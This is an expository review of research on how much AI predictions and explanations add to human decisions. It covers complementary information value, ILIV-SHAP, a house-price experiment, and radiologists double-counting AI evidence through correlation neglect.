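In their other application, Guo and colleagues examine which of five AI image models would add most to radiologists' reports. The data come from a large teaching hospital in Boston. The state is whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, according to two blood tests, and the payoff is again the Brier score. They trained the models on 12,228 X-rays and tested them on another 12,229.

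Every model added at least 20% of the total available information to what the radiologists' reports provided. The reports also added information beyond what each model provided. This is evidence that the radiologists and the models each had something to contribute. A comparison of accuracy couldn't have shown this. VisionTransformer added slightly more than the other models, and Inception v3 slightly less.

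The 20% figure probably overstates what radiologists were missing. A rule-based program had reduced their written reports to labels of positive, negative or uncertain for each symptom. As with the doctor whose beliefs the hospital recorded as "ill" or "healthy", a model can appear to add information that the radiologist knew but the labels left out. The radiologists were also describing an image, not predicting a blood test result, so the labels weren't really decisions about that result.

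*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the reports instead. It trains a language model to read a report alongside an image model's prediction and list the findings that would improve on the prediction. The training reward is the list's complementary value. A list receives no reward if it includes a finding absent from the report, so inventing findings cannot raise the reward. An empty list receives the full reward when nothing in the report would help.

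To check the method, they created a task with a known answer. They generated outcomes from a full set of findings, and predictions from a set that left out edema and pleural effusion (fluid in the lungs and fluid around them). A good list should therefore include those two findings when they matter, and the trained model could recover such missing findings. Unlike most explanations, which describe why a model made its prediction, the list shows the user what the prediction left out.

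### When nobody knows the payoffs

The researchers chose the Brier score, and a hospital's real payoffs might favour a different model. Doctors may not agree on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether one signal is better under every possible payoff function, which is Blackwell's criterion.

No one can test every payoff function separately, but for a yes/no state it is enough to test a family of simple scoring rules, called V-shaped rules. Every decision problem is equivalent to some proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of V-shaped ones. Each V-shaped rule has a threshold $\mu$, the probability at which the best action changes. Apart from scale, the penalty is $\mu$ for a false alarm and $1-\mu$ for a miss. The original umbrella payoffs are an example with a threshold of 1/3, since the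 loss from carrying an unnecessary umbrella is half the loss from a soaking. The Brier score is a mixture that weights all thresholds equally.

If a signal is at least as good at every threshold, it is at least as good under any mixture of them. Writing $R_\mu$ for the ideal agent's payoff under the rule with threshold $\mu$, signal $V_1$ adds at least as much as $V_2$ to the decisions $D$ in every problem if

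$$R_\mu(D\cup V_1)\ge R_\mu(D\cup V_2)\quad\text{for all }\mu\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

For walkers with no other information, the barometer and the radar fail this test, because the radar is better at a threshold of 1/3 and the barometer at 1/11. A failure like this is still useful because it shows which signal is better at which thresholds. A hospital may be able to say roughly where its threshold lies even if it can't name exact payoffs.

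In the X-ray task, Guo and colleagues compared the models at thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer added the most to the reports at every threshold and Inception v3 the least, so the ranking doesn't depend on using the Brier score. Guo and colleagues describe VisionTransformer as more informative than the other models in Blackwell's sense. But complementary value measures only what a model adds to these reports, so the order could differ for another group of radiologists. The differences were also slight, and all the estimates come from the same test images, so an advantage due to chance could appear at many neighbouring thresholds.

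The check also assumes that the same payoffs apply to every patient. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. If they do, an analyst would need to repeat the check within each age group, because a model that is better at every threshold for all patients together could still be worse for the younger ones.

### Whether people realise the value

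To see whether complementary value predicts how much people actually gain, Guo and colleagues used a 2022 dataset by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which 1,088 people answered yes/no questions in four subject areas and gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. The scores are squared errors:

| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Actual fall in people's error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
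| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues say that complementary value predicts the improvement across these tasks, but it does so only roughly. The AI had the least to add on cities, yet people improved more than twice as much there as on the census questions. They achieved 37% of the possible gain on cities and 12% on the census. It is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to the information itself, because there are only four tasks and they differ in many other ways. Guo and colleagues' experiment on house prices is a better test because they designed two AI models with nearly equal accuracy but different complementary value.

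## The value of a single prediction or explanation

The house-price experiment also tested a new kind of explanation, which shows where a model's prediction contains information people don't already have. Complementary value can't show this by itself because it is an average over all of a model's predictions, some of which may be very useful to a person and others not at all.

### What one forecast is worth

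The rain forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 17 on an average day to a walker who would otherwise leave the umbrella at home. All of that value comes from the 38% of days when it predicts rain. On those days, the walker loses 63.16 on average without the umbrella and 18.42 with it, so a prediction of rain is worth 44.74. A prediction of dry weather is worth nothing, because the walker would leave the umbrella at home anyway.

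Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, an alternative title for *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define this quantity as the *instance-level information value*, or ILIV. Their definition also covers an agent who hears something false:

$$\text{ILIV}^{v}(v';D)=r^{v}(v';D)-r^{v}(\varnothing;D)$$

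Here $v$ is the real signal, $v'$ is the signal that the ideal agent hears, and $D$ is the person's own decision, which the agent also sees. The first term is the agent's average payoff over all the cases in which the real signal was $v$. The second is its average payoff over the same cases when it sees only the person's decision. For a walker with no other information, the values are:

| | Hears "rain" | Hears "dry" |
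|---|---|---|
| Real forecast is rain | 44.74 | 0 |
| Real forecast is dry | −35.48 | 0 |

The agent believes what it hears, so a false signal is never worth more than the true one. A false report of rain makes the walker carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 10%, which is on average 35.48 worse than hearing nothing. The value of a true signal is never negative, and its average over all cases is the complementary information value.

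### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

The false signals are needed for the new explanation, which adapts a 2017 method called SHAP. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features that produced it, using Shapley values. Suppose a model predicts $120,000 for a small house built of poor materials, and its expected prediction depends as follows on what is known about the house:

| Known features | Expected prediction |
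|---|---|
| None | $180,000 |
| Size only | $150,000 |
| Materials only | $160,000 |
| Both | $120,000 |

If size comes first, it lowers the prediction by $30,000 and materials then lower it by another $30,000. If materials come first, they lower it by $20,000 and size by $40,000. SHAP averages over the two orders and credits size with −$35,000 and materials with −$25,000. The credits add up to the whole difference between this prediction and the average one. For $m$ features, with $g(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, the credit of feature $i$ is

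$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[g(S\cup\{i\})-g(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so software often works from a sample of them.

The result also depends on what the software assumes about the missing features. It can set them to a fixed reference value, draw them at random from other cases, or draw them from cases with similar values for the known features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such versions and finds that they can rank the same features differently.

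SHAP scores a feature by how much it moves the prediction, even if that movement is of no use to the user. ILIV-SHAP uses the same formula but replaces each expected prediction $g(S)$ with $\text{ILIV}^{f(x)}(g(S);D)$, the value to an ideal agent of hearing $g(S)$ as the model's prediction when the real prediction is $f(x)$. In Guo and colleagues' demonstration on predicting re-offending, one defendant's record of a single prior offence changed the prediction by −0.139, the second-largest effect of any feature, but added only about 0.007 to the value of the prediction for someone who already had the human judgement.

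The calculation depends less on the human judgement than this suggests. For the small house, suppose that estimates are scored by squared error and that the ideal agent adopts whatever prediction it is given. Its squared error (in thousands of dollars, squared) is then 3,600 higher if it is given $180,000 instead of $120,000, 1,600 higher if it is given $160,000, and 900 higher if it is given $150,000. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is 2,150 for size and 1,450 for materials, so size gets 60% of the total, compared with 58% under SHAP.

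The person's own guess has no effect on these credits. Someone who had noticed only that the house was small would get the same explanation as someone who had noticed only its materials. The guess also cancels out if the ideal agent takes a weighted average of the guess and the prediction, since the guess then contributes the same amount whatever the prediction is. Under squared error, what people already know can change the ranking of the features only if the agent's best estimate doesn't move in proportion to the prediction.

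With real data that may well happen. On one sample screen from the house-price experiment, the top-ranked feature was one that people couldn't interpret. It had moved the prediction by $6,200, less than half as much as the number of fireplaces. (The SHAP credits on the two sample screens for that model imply average predictions of about $157,000 and $229,000. A model has only one average, so some of the displayed figures may be wrong.)

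### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the United States and gave each of them 12 houses from a set of 733 in Ames, Iowa. Participants guessed the price of every house from six features, then went through the houses again and revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Construction year, living area, garage size and number of fireplaces were easy to understand. The other two features were the remodelling year and a rating of the materials, which the researchers rescaled and labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them.

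One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that it would be no more accurate than the second:

| | High-value model | Low-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of the price | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Complementary value (squared error) | 650 million | 370 million |
| Complementary value (percentage points of error) | 4.61 | 2.00 |

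About a third of the participants saw only the prediction. Another third also saw SHAP credits, and the rest saw SHAP credits with the features ranked by ILIV-SHAP and the most valuable ones highlighted. The researchers calculated the ILIV-SHAP scores from other people's earlier guesses, so the highlights showed what a typical person was missing.

Participants earned $3 plus a bonus that fell as their squared error rose. At the researchers' conversion rate, the high-value model's information was worth about 22 cents to an ideal agent and the low-value model's about 12 cents. The researchers highlighted a feature only if it was worth at least 25 cents by itself, which is more than the average value of a whole prediction, so the highlighted cases were unusually informative.

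The preregistered analysis estimated how far people's average error fell after they saw the advice, in percentage points of the price:

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Low-value model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the new explanation helped people more than SHAP or no explanation did, and that complementary value can identify which model will help people most. To support the second conclusion, they compare the models across all three conditions, where error fell by 6.24 points with the high-value model and 5.96 with the low-value one.

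The table doesn't support the second conclusion. The overall difference of 0.28 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests), and it comes entirely from the last column. In the other two, the low-value model did slightly better. A manager who chose the high-value model and then showed its predictions in the usual way would have gained nothing. At most, the measure identified the more helpful model for people who also saw where the extra information was.

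The models may have performed alike because most of the improvement didn't depend on new information. Complementary value measures what a model can add to the best possible use of people's first guesses, and for the low-value model that was only 2 points. People who saw its predictions without an explanation improved by 6.33 points, so at least four of those points must have come from correcting errors in their first guesses, such as guessing too high across the board. Either model could help with that. Complementary value doesn't count this kind of help, which was probably the larger part of the advice's benefit in this experiment.

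The new explanation's effect also depended on the model. It raised people's improvement by about a point with the high-value model and lowered it by about a point with the low-value model. Averaged over both models, people improved by 6.14 points with the new explanation and 6.15 with no explanation. The researchers had predicted a benefit only for the high-value model, so this doesn't contradict their hypothesis, but a designer would want to know why the highlights seemed to reduce the improvement with the low-value model.

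Even the favourable result is less certain than it looks, because the published confidence intervals, such as 6.50 to 7.38 for the best group, are calculated as if the 840 revised guesses of 70 people were independent. If the analysis counted each person once, the intervals would be about three and a half times as wide, and the difference between 6.94 and 5.88 would no longer be clear.

The regression is a bigger concern. As printed, its formula has a term for each combination of model and explanation and a term for the round (before or after advice), but no term that lets the effect of advice differ between groups. It therefore assumes, roughly, that advice shrinks every group's errors by the same proportion. If that proportion were 15%, a group that started with an average error of 40% would show a fall of 6 percentage points, and one that started at 46% would show a fall of 6.9. Large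 errors after the advice would even make a group's improvement look larger, because they raise the estimate of its errors in both rounds.

If the researchers fitted the formula as printed, the table may mostly show which groups made larger errors overall. The appendix contains some weak evidence for this. The group with the largest reported improvement also gave final estimates furthest from the AI's predictions, by 30% of the sale price on average, compared with 21% for SHAP and 23% for no explanation. The AI was usually close to the true price, so people whose estimates were far from its predictions probably made larger errors. The researchers instead take these figures to mean that the new explanation doesn't make people anchor on the AI. The evidence is weak because a few extreme guesses account for much of the 30%.

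Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept with complementarity built in, and they call for tests in real workflows. That seems the right way to treat it. A simple comparison of each group's errors before and after the advice, using one number per participant, would resolve much of the doubt.

### Why an ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

SHAP without the highlights made no visible difference with either model. Other studies have found similar results with professionals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including fraud analysts, who saw either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. None improved their performance, though explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual measures of an explanation's quality, such as how faithfully it reflects the model, didn't predict whether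 people found it clear.

When an explanation doesn't help, it may be poor, or the task may leave little room for any explanation to help. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that most studies can't distinguish these causes. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues try to distinguish them by asking what an explanation could contribute to a particular decision, starting with an ideal agent.

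Their first result is that it contributes nothing. Write $X$ for the features of a case, $\hat Y$ for the model's prediction and $Z$ for an explanation computed from the two. Then

$$R(X\cup\hat Y\cup Z)=R(X\cup\hat Y)$$

The proof uses Blackwell's theorem. Anyone who has the features and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the same computation, so the explanation adds no information. In the small-house example, the ideal agent could work out that size accounts for −$35,000. If the agent sees every input the model used, the prediction is redundant too, for the same reason.

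Some explanation methods involve random sampling, but this does not change the result, because the randomness is unrelated to the state. Replacing one method with another does not help either, because the usual explanations are all garblings of the information a rational agent already gets from the features, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*.

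The result depends on the agent seeing the features. An agent who knows only that the model predicted $120,000 can learn from a SHAP display that the house has poor materials. The explanation then reveals part of the input, which the designer could have shown directly.

An explanation can therefore help people who see the features only if they aren't ideal agents. The appendix describes some ways this can happen. One agent gets a noisy version of the features, as a tired reader might, and benefits if the explanation is easier to read than the features. Another has accurate beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation may help this agent judge whether the model is right, for example by showing whether the model relied on the features that ought to matter. A third knows nothing about how features or predictions relate to outcomes, so an explanation helps only if it gives direct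 information about the state, such as the chance that the prediction is correct.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues turn this into three quantities that researchers can estimate. Here $D$ again stands for people's decisions without the explanation:

| Value | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | $R(X)-R(\varnothing)$ | Past cases with outcomes |
| Human-complementary | $R(X)-R(D)$ | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
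| Behavioural | People's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it | An experiment that assigns the explanation at random |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much anyone could gain by using the features perfectly. If it is close to zero, researchers should choose another task. Once people's unaided decisions are available, researchers can use the human-complementary value to judge the task in the same way. If people may know things that aren't in the features, the benchmark becomes $R(X\cup D)$.

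To compare individual explanations, the researchers split the theoretical value into two parts. The first, $R(Z)-R(\varnothing)$, is the value of the explanation by itself. The second, $R(X)-R(Z)$, is available only to someone who also uses the features. They split the human-complementary value the same way, and $R(D\cup Z)-R(D)$ is the value that the explanation alone adds to people's decisions.

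They suggest judging the theoretical value by its ratio to the no-information baseline, but that ratio depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every umbrella payoff would leave the forecast worth 17 but move the baseline from −30 to 70. It is safer to compare one value of information with another.

The behavioural value is negative when an explanation makes decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretical value when people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the prior might have helped as much.

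### What the framework finds in practice

The paper's running example is whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. The ideal agent therefore orders a biopsy when disease is more likely than not. Under these scores, a missed disease and an unnecessary biopsy are equally bad. Few doctors would weigh them equally, but the researchers chose 0.5 only for demonstration.

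With data from chest X-rays, the theoretical value is about 0.12. The features added roughly that much to the value of the recorded decisions, so the decisions were worth almost nothing to the ideal agent. This is less alarming because the decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, not from doctors choosing whether to do a biopsy. Explanations that showed the most similar past case carried more information on their own than lists of important features did, but every type omitted most of the value in the X-rays.

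The researchers then reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps of important words and examples of similar reviews each carried 40% to 50% of the theoretical value by themselves, and 26% to 39% of the human-complementary value. All the explanations improved people's accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of important words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
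| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Guo and colleagues find these gains unsurprising because unaided people had a lot of room to improve at the task. That doesn't fully explain the last row, where random highlights produced about 70% of the gain from real ones without showing which words matter. Participants in this experiment would have done best by always following the AI, so anything that encouraged them to follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. A positive behavioural value is therefore poor evidence that people used the information in an explanation, unless the experiment includes an uninformative explanation for comparison.

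The other reanalysis uses book and beer reviews from the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that also supplied the LSAT questions. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative. Three kinds of explanation highlighted words in favour of the AI's first choice, words for both answers, or a mixture that depended on the case. Experts wrote a fourth kind. With one exception among the book reviews, the explanations alone added almost no information to that already in people's decisions. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

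Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this failure. It might have, but the prediction is based on the information in the explanations alone. Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation can help people make better use of the features, and no calculation on past cases shows whether it will. The random heatmaps, for example, improved accuracy without pointing to anything useful.

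The last demonstration is an audit of a language model. The state is whether the model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations list the internal features that were most active while the model processed a text. These features were found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. The theoretical value of the lists, meaning their value to an ideal agent, rose until they contained three features and then levelled off, with only about 4% of the total value left to gain. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors. Its accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and by 4 points with five, so it used little of the available information. It kept improving after the theoretical value had levelled off, which suggests that repetition helps an imperfect reader. It is unknown whether human auditors would behave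 the same way.

In this task, unlike the others, the decision is about the model. The researchers assigned texts to the two models at random, so a text contains no information about which model processed it. The internal features do, because they depend on the model's training. An agent who sees the text and the output but doesn't know which model produced the output can't compute the explanation, so the proof that explanations add nothing doesn't apply. An explanation can therefore give even an ideal agent new evidence about the model, though it would be redundant for a decision about a house or a patient.

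## How informative advice can make decisions worse

Informative advice can make decisions worse when people overestimate its accuracy. For example, if a forecast is right 53% of the time, a walker who carries an umbrella whenever it predicts rain does slightly worse than one who never hears it. Advice can also make decisions worse when people know exactly how accurate it is. They may count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgement and again in the algorithm's, or stop looking for evidence they would otherwise have found.

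### One test, counted twice

Suppose that half of a doctor's patients have a disease, and her test for it is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. Treating an ill patient gains 1 point, treating a healthy one loses 9, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 90%. A positive test raises the chance to only 80%, so she treats nobody and scores 0.

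She now gets an AI that reads the same test and reports what it shows. When the test is positive, the AI says that the patient is ill. This tells her nothing new, and the chance of disease is still 80%. But if she takes the AI's report for a second, independent test, she multiplies the odds by four twice. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94%, and she treats the patient. The average payoff of each such treatment is

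$$0.8\times1-0.2\times9=-1$$

Half of her patients test positive, so the AI costs her 0.5 per patient on average.

Her mistake is *correlation neglect*, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same source. If the AI had run a separate test with independent errors, 94% would have been correct, and treating patients with two positive results would have gained 0.41 per patient. The AI is 80% accurate in both cases, so she can't tell from its accuracy which case she is in.

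The mistake is harmless at many payoffs. If treatment were worthwhile above 60%, for example, she would treat every patient who tests positive, with or without the inflated 94%.

### Information gained and information misused

Amin and colleagues separate what advice could add from what people lose by misusing it. Write $\delta^*$ for the ideal decision given both the human's and the AI's information, and $\hat\delta$ for the decision the person actually makes. Under squared error, and a wider family of losses that includes the logarithmic one, they prove that

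$$\text{benefit of the AI}=v(A\mid H)-\mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta^*,\hat\delta)\big]$$

The first term is the AI's marginal value to an ideal agent who already has the person's knowledge. The second is a behavioural penalty, which under squared error is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the ideal one. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

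The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two actions, such as treating or not. The same accounting still applies if the penalty is defined as the payoff the person loses by deciding less well than the ideal agent. For the doctor, the marginal value is 0 and the penalty is 0.5.

The formula assumes that people make perfect use of their own information before they get the AI's advice. It can therefore make advice look worse than it is, because it leaves out any benefit from advice correcting people's mistakes, as seems to have happened in the house-price experiment.

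### A shared pool of evidence

To work out when the penalty is larger, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally informative cues about some quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure next month. The person and the AI each see some of the cues and report the average of those they saw. The *overlap coefficient* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person has also seen.

They argue that $\lambda$ depends more on the field than on the quality of the AI. Suppose a person already knows a third of the cues an AI can reach, and the AI draws its cues at random from these. She will then know about a third of the AI's cues whether it draws a hundred or a thousand. A better AI draws more cues, but she still knows about the same share of them. This stops being true if the AI gains access to a new kind of data, or if people start attending to different things.

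The person in the model knows how accurate she and the AI are, but treats their errors as independent. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior, the person's signal and the AI's signal. Each cue adds the same amount of precision. With $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$, her expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The first term is the error she would have if the signals really were independent. The second is the error added by overlap, both because she double counts the shared information and because overlapping advice contains less new information.

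Suppose that she has seen 100 cues, and that the prior is as informative as another 100. If the precision of 100 cues is set to 1, her error without advice is 0.5. Advice from an AI with 30 cues, 20 of which she has already seen, would lower an ideal agent's error by 0.009. But she counts the 20 shared cues twice, which adds 0.020, so her error rises by about 0.010 overall.

The AI helps her at every level of ability if $\lambda$ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds

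$$\tau_{\text{aug}}=(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

The AI alone does better than the person using it once its precision exceeds

$$\tau_{\text{auto}}=\frac{1}{4\lambda}\Big(k+\sqrt{k^2+8\lambda(\tau_0+\tau_H)\tau_H}\Big)$$

where $k=\tau_H-2\lambda\tau_0$. As overlap grows, the first threshold rises and the second falls. They meet when

$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

which is 75% in the example with 100 cues. With more overlap than that, the person with the AI is never the best choice, and the better of the two alone wins. The table shows how many cues the AI must have for each arrangement to give the smallest error:

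| Overlap | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Never | Below 200 | Above 200 |
| 2/3 | Below 67 | 67 to 111 | Above 111 |
| 9/10 | Below 100 | Never | Above 100 |

An ideal agent would always belong in the middle column, because she would weight the shared cues correctly. The AI alone eventually does best only because the person keeps giving those cues too much weight. When the AI's estimate already reflects most of what the person knows, adding her opinion mainly counts her own cues again.

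Amin and colleagues' model doesn't quite support their conclusion that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, because some cues may stay out of the AI's reach. Suppose it can reach only 150 cues, 50 of which the person has seen. The overlap is one third, so the AI would need 200 cues to do better alone than with a person who double-counts. Even after it has used all 150, its error is 0.40 alone and 0.37 with that person. How far automation goes therefore depends on how much of the evidence remains available only to people.

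The model suggests two remedies. Developers can reduce the overlap by training an AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Or they can show which parts of a recommendation rest on evidence the user has already seen.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people double-count evidence when they can see exactly how it overlaps. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, who had averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively.

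In one round, the four computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover each hidden estimate by doubling an intermediary's report and subtracting 12. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88, because it counts A's estimate of 12 far too much. In the earlier version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2013), the median guess in this round was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

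Enke and Zimmermann combined all ten rounds by putting guesses on a scale where 0 is the best guess and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. In the published version, the typical participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the stakes left the score for overlapping reports almost unchanged, at 0.65. Participants also differed greatly. When they sorted participants into three types, about 14% were close to the best guess and 69% were close to complete neglect.

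Scores didn't improve over the ten rounds, but participants received no feedback between rounds, so this is weak evidence that people can't learn. More encouragingly, the typical score with overlapping reports was zero in a simpler version of the task. The 2013 paper had suggested that people lacked the ability to handle correlated evidence. The published article concludes that most had the necessary skills but approached the problem in the wrong way, and that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects. This supports marking shared evidence on the screen.

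People don't neglect correlation in every setting. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants overvalued signals with moderate or strong correlation and undervalued signals with weak correlation. They note that this can happen if people also think each signal is more precise than it is. A model of pure correlation neglect may therefore exaggerate the damage when correlation is weak.

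### Radiologists with an AI

The participants in these experiments knew exactly who had talked to whom, but doctors who use an AI seldom know so much about its sources. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists, who always saw the X-ray, also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

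Most participants read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings so that they would forget the cases. A further 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgements of a patient with and without advice.

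Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers compared answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's opinion with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information to add.

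Access to the AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their answers 18% closer to those predictions. The advice helped when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when the prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident without the AI that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would produce this pattern. They modelled a radiologist's final log-odds as a weighted sum of her own log-odds and the evidence from the AI. An ideal radiologist who allowed for the overlap between the two would give both a weight of 1. The best-fitting model gave the radiologist's own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, and assumed that she treated the two as independent. Radiologists therefore seem to have made two mistakes: giving the AI too little weight and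 ignoring the overlap.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction and make a worse decision. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change to her decision is an improvement.

For example, suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI examines the same image and predicts 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, she takes it as further evidence for the condition and, with the estimated weights, raises her estimate to about 67%. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, which may be a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an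 ideal reader would have lowered them.

The researchers sorted cases by how a reader who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI, and compared the change in radiologists' error with the change they estimated for an ideal reader. Negative numbers are improvements, and the average error was about 0.22:

| Response of a reader who ignores overlap | Share of cases | Radiologists | Ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
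| Right direction, no further than the ideal | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by the share of cases, the radiologists' changes almost exactly cancel out, while an ideal reader would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or a third. The model with both mistakes predicts the direction of all three changes but is less accurate about their size. In the first row, it predicts an improvement of 0.018, but the actual improvement was five times as large.

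Amin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of correlation neglect, but in their model people give the AI its full weight. If a person instead gives a weak AI a weight of $b$ and her own signal its full weight, then by the same algebra the AI harms her only when overlap exceeds $1-b/2$. This threshold is 50% at full weight and 87% at a weight of 0.26. Distrust of the AI therefore partly protects people who double-count, and training that raised their trust without teaching them about overlap could make their decisions worse.

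Agarwal and colleagues also studied who should read each case. The AI helped radiologists most often when it was confident that a condition was absent, but in those cases the AI did even better alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. The best policy they found therefore sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis is so harmful that radiologists' time hardly matters, this policy has people read only 51% of the cases of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), mostly without AI.

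This policy depends on the behaviour of radiologists who had spent a short time with one AI, a model published in 2019, and people may change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an approved AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first but only 12% by the second year, so the assumption that people never change how they use AI is wrong, at least here. But they could agree with the AI more often without combining its evidence correctly, and the figures don't show whether they had learned to allow for overlap.

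### When advice replaces a check

Advice can also make decisions worse when people make no mistakes. Suppose a correct answer to a yes/no question pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and checking costs 0.2. Without advice, a person has an even chance of guessing right, so she checks every time and is always right, for a net payoff of 0.8.

She now gets advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time. Checking would raise her chance of being right by 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 she would lose by doing it. So she stops checking and follows the AI. Her net payoff rises to 0.85, while her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

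A slightly worse AI would not have hurt her accuracy. If it were right 79% of the time, she would keep checking and get every answer right. At 81%, she stops checking, and her accuracy drops by 19 points. Her accuracy recovers only as the AI improves further.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a general theory of this effect. In the model, a person with correct beliefs gets free advice from an AI, updates by Bayes' rule, and then decides how much more information to buy before acting. She maximises her payoff minus the cost of the information. Decision quality is the payoff of her final action without subtracting that cost.

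Let $G(\mu)$ be the decision quality she reaches if she starts from belief $\mu$ and then investigates as much as suits her. Advice replaces her initial belief $\mu_0$ with one of several beliefs $\mu_y$, which have probabilities $\alpha_y$ and average out to $\mu_0$. It lowers decision quality exactly when

$$\sum_y \alpha_y\,G(\mu_y)<G(\mu_0)$$

Chen and colleagues prove that no advice can make decisions worse, from any starting belief, if and only if $G$ is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The person who pays 0.2 for a check has a $G$ that isn't convex. It equals 1 while her best guess has less than an 80% chance of being right, drops to 0.8 at 80%, and then climbs back to 1 as that chance rises to 100%.

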